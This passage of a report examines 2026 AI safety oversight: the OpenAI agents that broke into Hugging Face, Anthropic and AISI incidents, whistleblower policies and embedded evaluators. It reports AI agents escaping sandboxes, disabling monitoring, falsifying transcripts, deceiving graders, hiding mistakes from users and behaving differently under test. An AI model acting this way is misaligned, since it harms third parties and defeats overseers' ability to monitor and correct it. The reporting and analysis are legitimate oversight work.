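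### What insiders can find

Two OpenAI findings from autumn 2026 help the case for in-house safety research. In early October, the company reported that agents it was running internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. About a month later, it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. The Associated Press reports both findings in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

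Someone who could only send questions to a finished model would have had almost no chance of making the first discovery, because noticing a missing alert requires comparing what an agent did with what the monitor recorded. Outsiders could study the second question using public models, but a developer can also include models it has not released and may see a worrying trend months earlier.

These findings show that somebody needs deep access, though not that the person must be an employee. METR's embedded researcher found flaws in Anthropic's monitors too. An outsider may need longer to learn the system, but employees may overlook flaws in a monitor that they or their friends built.

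In-house research can also help people outside the company. OpenAI has released tests of "monitorability", or how well people can oversee a model, for instance by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. A university could use those tests to compare models from several developers. This would be a good division of labour if the developers also let the university test their newest systems.

### Who speaks and who stays silent

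In June 2024, a group of current and former employees published an open letter, often called the "Right to Warn" letter, asking AI companies to be more transparent and to protect whistleblowers better. The signatories included the former OpenAI researchers Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright, Jacob Hilton and Daniel Ziegler. Several OpenAI employees signed anonymously because they feared retaliation, and two people with experience at Google DeepMind also signed, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'reckless' race for dominance* (2024). OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

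Senator Grassley, writing to OpenAI about its contracts, explained that the letter asked companies to exempt staff from non-disclosure agreements so that they could warn regulators and the public about risks. OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign terms that let it take back shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Kahn reports that they could lose the shares even for acknowledging that the clause existed. Altman said he had not known about the provision, was embarrassed by it and had never used it. OpenAI later told senators that it would not enforce non-disparagement terms unless the company and the employee had each agreed not to criticise the other.

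These contracts are one reason resignations and silence are both unreliable evidence of what employees think. People who resign and give interviews are likely to be unhappier than colleagues who stay. But until 2024 the contracts gave some unhappy people a strong financial reason to keep quiet. Those who stay may also own shares that would lose value if the public came to distrust the company.

Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left by August 2024, but they did not necessarily agree with Leike. Schulman, one of the eight, wrote in his farewell message that he was not leaving for lack of support for alignment research and that OpenAI's leaders were keen to invest in it, according to 24 Kanal's *OpenAI продовжує трясти*. He wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to technical work. Farewell messages tend to be polite, and he did choose to do that work at a competitor,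 but it would be wrong to count him as agreeing with Leike.

Specific claims made by several people deserve more weight. Saunders (2024) told a Senate committee that the Superalignment team's leaders and many of its key researchers resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed, which matches what Leike wrote and what Kahn's sources said. Saunders blamed industry-wide incentives and doubted that OpenAI would be ready in time for systems that can hide their misbehaviour. His account of the shortage is useful evidence because he worked on the problem, but his forecast depends on the same uncertain arguments as anyone else's.

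Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested. Giving up that money is a good sign that he believed what he said, but it doesn't show that he was right. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face attack contributed to his resignation, although OpenAI's agents had carried it out. His departure is therefore better evidence of one researcher's view of the whole industry than of how Anthropic treats its safety staff.

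Company statements need the same scrutiny. OpenAI has an interest in telling customers and regulators that its culture is healthy, so the claim is weak evidence without records to support it. Its admission that agents could turn off monitoring is more credible because it makes the company look bad.

### A channel for complaints

In January 2026, OpenAI published a longer policy on how staff can raise concerns. Employees can go to their manager or other internal teams, or use an anonymous reporting service, which OpenAI (2026) says it introduced in April 2024. The policy bans retaliation, including dismissal and subtler punishments such as isolating someone.

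OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) separates misconduct from safety concerns. For misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, then investigates and normally gives an update within 30 days. The Compliance team and relevant experts review safety concerns, checking whether the right people made the decision in question with enough information. They can refer concerns to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or a committee of the board. OpenAI states that this review isn't a formal investigation.

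Suppose an engineer reports to Compliance that four days are too few to test a new model. Compliance could close the case after finding that the Safety Advisory Group had approved the short test. The engineer would know that someone had considered the problem, but nobody would have to decide whether four days were enough. If the engineer instead alleged that a manager had knowingly skipped a test that company rules required, that could count as misconduct, and OpenAI could investigate.

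This difference makes sense because many arguments about safety are honest disagreements in which nobody has broken a rule, and an investigator trained to find wrongdoing would be poorly suited to settle them. But the most important safety decisions may involve this kind of disagreement, and the policy gives a dissenting employee no way to appeal.

In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) judged that OpenAI's new policy at least partly met eight of the 13 recommendations AIWI had made about the previous one, including three of the five it considered critical. AIWI called the policy the most comprehensive of any frontier developer's. Anthropic had published a narrower one on breaches of its scaling policy, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published none.

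AIWI still found serious gaps. It couldn't tell how independent the Compliance team was from executives, or whether the ban on retaliation gave employees any rights they could enforce in court beyond those the law already guarantees. The policy also didn't commit OpenAI to monthly updates for whistleblowers or quarterly reports to directors. AIWI says California law requires both, though OpenAI might provide them in practice. AIWI's assessment was preliminary and based only on the policy's text. Figures on how many people had used the channel, and what happened to them afterwards, would be more informative.

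AIWI also warns that complaining internally can be dangerous, citing research in which internal whistleblowers made up over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This doesn't establish that internal reporting is riskier than going to a regulator. If 95% of whistleblowers complain internally first, they could make up most of the cases even if each faced a lower risk than those who went straight to a regulator.

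OpenAI's policy allows staff to report to government bodies without telling the company first. It lists regulators, law enforcement agencies and legislatures, but not journalists or outside evaluators. The company still forbids staff from revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures the law protects. An employee who helps an evaluator investigate the company therefore has to know which conversations are part of the job and which are unauthorised disclosures.

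### Three dismissals

That boundary came into dispute in October 2026, after OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety and alignment: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during METR's own inquiry. KJZZ and The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reported their accounts.

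| Employee | Reason the employee reports hearing from OpenAI | The employee's response |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody gave him details |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT staff to remove it |

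Korbak believes the real reason was that he had spent months warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three urged the company to preserve that ability, keep working with outside researchers and protect open discussion. They feared that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and Korbak and Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the affair as a reason to pull back from METR.

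OpenAI denies all of this. It first said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. In a 9 October statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said a thorough investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It told NPR that they had violated policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluation group. An internal memo said the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and did not fire people for raising concerns. OpenAI also said it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors.

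Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter. The three former employees have an interest in clearing their names and may not describe everything they did. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private. This is normal and can protect the people it dismissed, but it also prevents anyone from checking the company's most damaging claim. Balesni invited the company to put its specific concerns in writing. METR declined to comment.

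Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI's policy lists improper system access and unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct, so an employee could have broken a real rule. A company could also enforce such a rule more harshly against its critics. The best test would be to compare these cases with others in which staff kept access they no longer needed or gave an outside partner too much information. OpenAI's explanation would look weaker if it had usually issued a warning, but would be strongly supported if it had a history of dismissing people with no record of criticising it for similar conduct.

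If Korbak's description is accurate, OpenAI dismissed the person assigned to talk to METR over how he talked to METR, and gave him no details. Other employees may then struggle to know how much they can safely tell an evaluator, even if the company had a good but undisclosed reason. A written list of what staff may share with each outside partner would reduce the problem without requiring OpenAI to discuss anyone's case publicly.

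Before the dismissals, a group of state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to protect employees who reported unlawful or harmful conduct, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. OpenAI knew when it fired the three that officials were watching how it treated its critics, though the request doesn't show that retaliation took place. It may have been confident in its evidence, or it may have misjudged how the decision would look.

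### California takes OpenAI to court

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. He calls the Hugging Face attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety. No court has ruled on these allegations.

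The state claims that OpenAI engaged in unfair or deceptive business practices, partly by reassuring the public about its testing, and that its conduct was a public nuisance, meaning a harm or danger to a community or a considerable number of people. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports a further allegation that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped from the test environment.

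Bonta also refers to 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that these are cases in which OpenAI reported losing control of agents during testing, not confirmed cyberattacks. Nobody can use the number to compare OpenAI with its competitors without knowing how many tests the company ran and how serious each case was.

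OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit seemed to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The state disputes that the engagement was constructive. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), relaying a CyberScoop report, quotes the complaint, which accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages.

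Pusateri's reply is relevant to the claim about culture because if companies with quite different attitudes to safety had similar failures, the technology would explain more of the problem than OpenAI's priorities do. That would not excuse a company that saw warnings and carried on. Bonta could support his claim with internal messages in which managers rejected a safeguard because it would delay a model. OpenAI could answer with records of managers accepting delays when safety staff asked for them. A trial could bring out both kinds of document, which would be far better evidence than the anonymous interviews behind much of the Superalignment story.

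The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from unlawful conduct. It also asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, so the fines would matter only if the court counted far more violations. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models or to give up profits could cost much more.

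The suit may also affect what companies are willing to study. Bonta cites OpenAI's own report about agents disabling their monitoring and its research on the difficulty of supervising more capable models. Delaney and colleagues had expected fear of lawsuits to discourage such work, and a company lawyer could now point to this complaint as an example. But the state is also suing over allegedly misleading assurances, so a developer that stopped looking for problems while telling the public that its testing was safe would also be taking a legal risk.

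## The incidents of 2026: what company and outside investigators each found

OpenAI's own investigation supports part of California's claim that the company missed signs of trouble before the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders also investigated the attack, so readers can compare their findings with the company's.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability, and had tried to cut the test environment off from the internet. The agents still got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems, copied four private code repositories and reached some internal data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to a research model that the company used only internally, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

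### Who noticed

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The timeline in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) shows that the company's first useful alert came on 19 July and was about an attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure. While investigating that attack, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned it was responsible through this investigation. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

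The victim and a security alarm therefore uncovered the breach. No evaluator, inside or outside the company, was looking for it.

OpenAI had seen related behaviour much earlier. In May, agents in training began leaving each other messages in a shared store of software packages. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using this message board and agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the board again, this time during a hacking evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity crashed the store, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI closed the holes it knew about and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, but agents had a new message board running the next day.

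Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a company that missed some signs and failed to act on others. The failure to act seems more serious. Nearly eight weeks passed between the internal team's observation and the discovery on 20 July, and OpenAI writes that the leaders in charge of incident response hadn't grasped the significance of the message board in early July. A rule about who must be told of such behaviour and who can stop a run might have helped, but it isn't clear that more alignment research would have.

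### Two reports on one day

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day that METR and Redwood Research published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The page counts below come from Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
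| Length | 37 pages | 91 pages |
| Period | May to late July | 26 June to 13 July, mostly from 7 July |
| Warning signs in May | Covered | Out of scope |
| Attack on OpenAI's own systems | Covered | Out of scope |
| Why safeguards failed, and what to change | Covered | Out of scope |
| How agents reasoned and worked together | One part of the report | Main subject |

OpenAI set these limits, so the facts most damaging to its managers, such as the decision on 27 June to let the evaluation continue, come from OpenAI itself. Disclosing them counts in the company's favour, and against the assumption that only outsiders will publish bad news. But nobody outside the company has checked whether the list of missed warnings is complete. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and was not asked to confirm anything in it.

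OpenAI also corrected its account as it learned more, adding dated updates to its first notice of 21 July. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such corrections are a strength as long as a company makes them openly. One update stated that Astra, the model OpenAI was about to release, was not involved. The technical report adds that another model in Astra's family took part in the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The two statements are compatible, but the second is more informative for customers.

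### Six days on site

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood did the outside work. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July. As usual, METR took no payment beyond free use of the developer's models. The team used about $400,000 worth.

The investigators were due to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which are records of everything an agent did along with its written reasoning. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators wrote that the set might be incomplete, OpenAI invited them back a third time and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board.

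The outside investigators could then check how complete their transcripts were. They took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. If they had left after two days, they would have had a much smaller sample, chosen by the company, and no good way to tell what was missing.

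The outside investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. But they had to request data because they couldn't search OpenAI's systems, and they couldn't question the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had also cut off its own researchers' access to the model.

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. For example, one agent's description of an attempt to slip malicious code into Hugging Face's private repository did not make clear that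 the attempt was deceptive. The investigators found no case of the model lying to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

The limits on scope also weakened the evidence about the period under study. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents gained enough control over the server to edit or delete messages. METR considers tampering unlikely because it never saw an agent succeed in deleting a message, but it could not rule tampering out because it had no transcripts from 19 July.

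### What the outsiders found

The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. About 700 of these agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. Some agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway. Agents also studied how to falsify their own transcripts. The investigators found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, and these entries were all small experiments that were easy to spot.

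They also traced the trouble to impossible tasks in the hacking test, ExploitGym. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the way the test requires. Agents given these tasks looked for a way to cheat and soon worked out how to generate the correct answers. They didn't submit these answers because they expected a grader to read their transcripts and disqualify them. Much of their effort over the following days went into fooling that grader, though as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

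The accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. When Hugging Face published its findings in July, Fortune reported that the agents had been looking in the company's datasets for answers to the test. OpenAI similarly writes that agents inferred Hugging Face might host solutions. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents attacked it mainly to learn how the grader worked, since they already had a way to produce the answers.

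METR's account deserves more weight on this point because METR could read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face could see only what they did on its systems. The two accounts may also describe different stages or different agents. But the difference affects the remedy, because hiding answer keys better would do little about agents that faced an impossible task and wanted to deceive the grader.

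### The terms of the visit

OpenAI agreed that METR could always describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. It limited the public version to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version, and removed some details of how the research model was trained. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions, apart from gaps marked in the text.

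The training details matter because they bear on the cause of the behaviour, which the investigators were not allowed to study. On 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR had published a list of what such an investigation should cover. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the list included whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR acknowledged that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. Six of the seven questions it then agreed with OpenAI resemble ones on its list, but none concerns training or fixes. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether ExploitGym had contributed to the problem.

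A footnote in METR's report is more troubling than the redactions. In it, the investigators write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions, but they had a conflict of interest like a rating agency's, even though no fee was involved. Readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been blunter.

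Despite OpenAI's influence, one of the investigators published an alarming personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, whose subtitle called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. But a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that OpenAI had demanded very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American plane crashes, and wanted the law to require this if companies won't offer it.

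The two reports also confirm each other less than they seem to, because OpenAI drew on METR's work in writing its own report and METR relied on OpenAI for its data. The security company CrowdStrike also helped validate OpenAI's findings, but as an adviser retained to assist OpenAI's lawyers.

### Anthropic revises its diagnosis

Anthropic began searching its own records after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. On 30 July it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which described three cases of Claude models breaking into real organisations' systems. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

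The search had covered about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. Preparing for an outside inquiry had improved the company's own detection before the inquiry started, although Anthropic might eventually have found the gap without it.

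Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, concedes that Anthropic should not have made such strong claims based on what the models wrote. Researchers had edited the evidence Mythos 5 saw and rerun the model from points in the original transcript. With stronger hints that the internet was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue.

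This is the best example in these incidents of what in-house researchers can do. They could rerun the model and examine its internal activity, while METR's team at OpenAI could do neither with the model that mattered most. The in-house researchers also reported embarrassing results. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which checks models' written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

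The sequence also shows that explaining an incident quickly can lead to mistakes. Anthropic told the public about three incidents within nine days of OpenAI's announcement, but its diagnosis was too favorable to its models, and it took another six weeks to replace it. A company could reasonably publish the facts quickly and explain them later.

Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents for eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. These terms are much broader than OpenAI's in August and would let METR look for a wider pattern. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that METR's report of 5 November, on how Anthropic uses AI in its own research, is a different project. That report therefore doesn't test Anthropic's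 explanation of the attacks.

### When the outside tester is part of the problem

The same outside partner built the evaluations in all four of Anthropic's incidents. BTW Media identifies it as Irregular, a company that tests AI models for cyber risks. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic, the client, attributed this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, according to BTW Media's summary of its July account. That explanation leaves open which company made the mistake.

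Outside staffing can add a point of failure because each organisation may assume that the other has closed the connection. A supplier that builds many tests can also repeat the same error, as the four incidents suggest. But the partner's involvement does not excuse Anthropic, which ran the evaluations on its own models and did not notice the January incident for about seven months. Anthropic has since set requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

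Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a public body, also had an incident after it deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking test, which was its normal practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. AISI published a report on this on 4 August and no longer gives models internet access in such tests. Because AISI had no product to sell, the incident suggests that removing the commercial motive does not by itself make testing safe.

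The evaluator METR disclosed on 31 August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March. This was one of two security incidents at METR this year. METR believes nobody reached sensitive information. A first scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. A similar theft could do more damage as evaluators get deeper access to unreleased models.

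### The incidents nobody has looked for

Anthropic's January incident might still be unknown if OpenAI's agents had not attacked a company that noticed the attack. A developer that has never searched its transcripts has nothing to report, and may look safer than one that searched 481 million of them. The known cases therefore can't show how often agents escape or which company's safeguards work best.

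OpenAI's staff and the outside investigators had different questions and records, and very different amounts of time, so their reports don't show which group is better at finding faults. A fairer test would give both groups the same transcripts and keep them apart until each had written up its findings.

On 23 October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared alongside a separate report by AISI, which had run the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The improvement might come from better training, or the newer models might have recognised that they were being tested, in which case their good behaviour may not last once they are in use.

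## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI: the terms compared

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to make their models more capable at a slower pace. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the first step in his plan was to have outside evaluators work inside the companies, and that he committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman then promised that evaluators at OpenAI would also have "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Both promises went far beyond the six days that METR and Redwood Research had spent at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. The contracts that followed are the best evidence of what each company will grant in practice.

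Agreeing on terms was difficult. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence about safety. For example, details of how a company rewarded a model during training could help a rival build a similar one and also explain why the model learned to deceive its graders.

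OpenAI had already tried a smaller version. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood tested the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they had an escort on site and their OpenAI devices never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact, and METR and Redwood had no right to reveal those redactions on their own. They still published that agents could have used one flaw to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor.

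### Six METR employees at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had office space, company laptops and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. The company also encourages staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which summarises reporting by TechCrunch.

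Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the models' internal design) remain off limits. Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak because evaluators may also work with its competitors. Clubic reports that Anthropic will generally try to share these details, after an internal review, when a question depends on them.

METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and the company cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction is unjustified, it can say so publicly without revealing the missing text. This gives Anthropic a reason to redact sparingly, since a public complaint from its own evaluator would be embarrassing. Readers would know about the dispute, though they couldn't judge who was right.

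It is not yet clear how narrow the categories for redaction are. UA.News lists customer data, privileged information and architecture, which, according to Reuters, METR can't see in the first place. Clubic reports that Anthropic regards details of training and computing power as commercial secrets. If those details can also be redacted, a report on how quickly the models are improving could lose most of its evidence.

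Anthropic's announcement set four requirements for embedded evaluators: expertise, independence, deep access and freedom to publish. Expertise includes understanding how a test can mislead, for instance when a model pretends to be aligned. Independence means that evaluators hold no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. An information barrier also prevents METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects from seeing the work of METR's embedded team. The barrier should reduce leaks, but it makes it harder for METR's other experts to catch the team's mistakes.

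METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | What a narrow investigation needs | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; evaluators can publicly challenge redactions |
| Third | Employee-like | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights afterwards. Anthropic also plans to work with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and was in talks with Hugging Face.

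The tiers let Anthropic try out an evaluator on a small job before trusting it with more. But an evaluator that hopes to move up a tier has a reason to avoid annoying the company during the trial, when it also needs the company's approval to publish. Letting first-tier evaluators publicly challenge redactions would reduce that pressure without giving them access to any more secrets.

Six people may also be too few. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, though it admits the parallel isn't exact. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies that large banks get whole teams of examiners, who follow procedures established over decades. He expects METR's six people to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. Krell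 has no inside knowledge of the arrangement, but the three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had the same problem.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire on 16 November, the day California sued it. The suit can't have prompted the agreements, since Transluce's announcement is dated three days earlier. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

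Apollo's published terms are the most detailed. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months to look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to secretly work against its developer's intentions or to weaken the controls on itself or its successors. This is a practical concern, because OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun leaving notes during training that told later versions to hide mistakes from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

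Apollo will test four claims, which OpenAI's announcement lists and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert controls.
- Strong tests and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims would fit into a safety case, and a failure of any one would be informative. For example, if models had an incentive to subvert controls but never did so in tests, the tests might be too weak. Apollo will get the relevant code and training data, records of training runs with the models' reasoning and rewards, and the ability to question checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training). TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, citing John Steidley of Palisade Research, another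 safety organisation, explains that only someone who sees the training data can tell whether a model does well on a test of whether it resists shutdown because its developer trained it for that test.

OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not because it would make OpenAI look bad. The same rule applies to redactions. OpenAI can still redact evidence behind a conclusion, but Apollo can then explain how this affects what readers can check.

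The rules for interviews are stricter. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest others. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the logs. If Apollo can't access the logs and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can only report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it may also keep the public from ever hearing an employee's warning about something that left no record.

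Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has a shorter pilot. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site, starting in early December. Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task properly. They will see selected tests, many transcripts, documents from safety cases and a handful of models with their unedited reasoning. They can ask for more access, and they will publish what they requested and whether OpenAI agreed.

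Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can request redactions. The more serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will test at least one. A research model of that kind carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found the same behaviour in another internal model, the public would not learn of it from the report.

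Transluce will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, and can also take disputes over access or redactions there. The committee can delay a release, so a finding could have an effect even if the public could not read it. Whether that is enough depends on how much the public trusts the committee.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't finalised the details.

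METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. METR will use checkpoints, records of the model's attempts and alerts from OpenAI's monitors to look for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors missed. It can set its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have also preliminarily agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

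The alignment assessment could be the most revealing of the four, because the first signs of trouble appeared during training, before the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this assessment is "less expansive" than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR's October proposal called for access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, but OpenAI agreed to much less, at least for the first phase.

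Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will use its own software to examine what happens inside OpenAI's models during training, find faults and help correct them. It will publish some of what it learns, but OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks this looks like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but Goodfire is in a poor position to judge models it helps to train.

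The table covers all five agreements. "Not reported" does not mean that the contract has no such term.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
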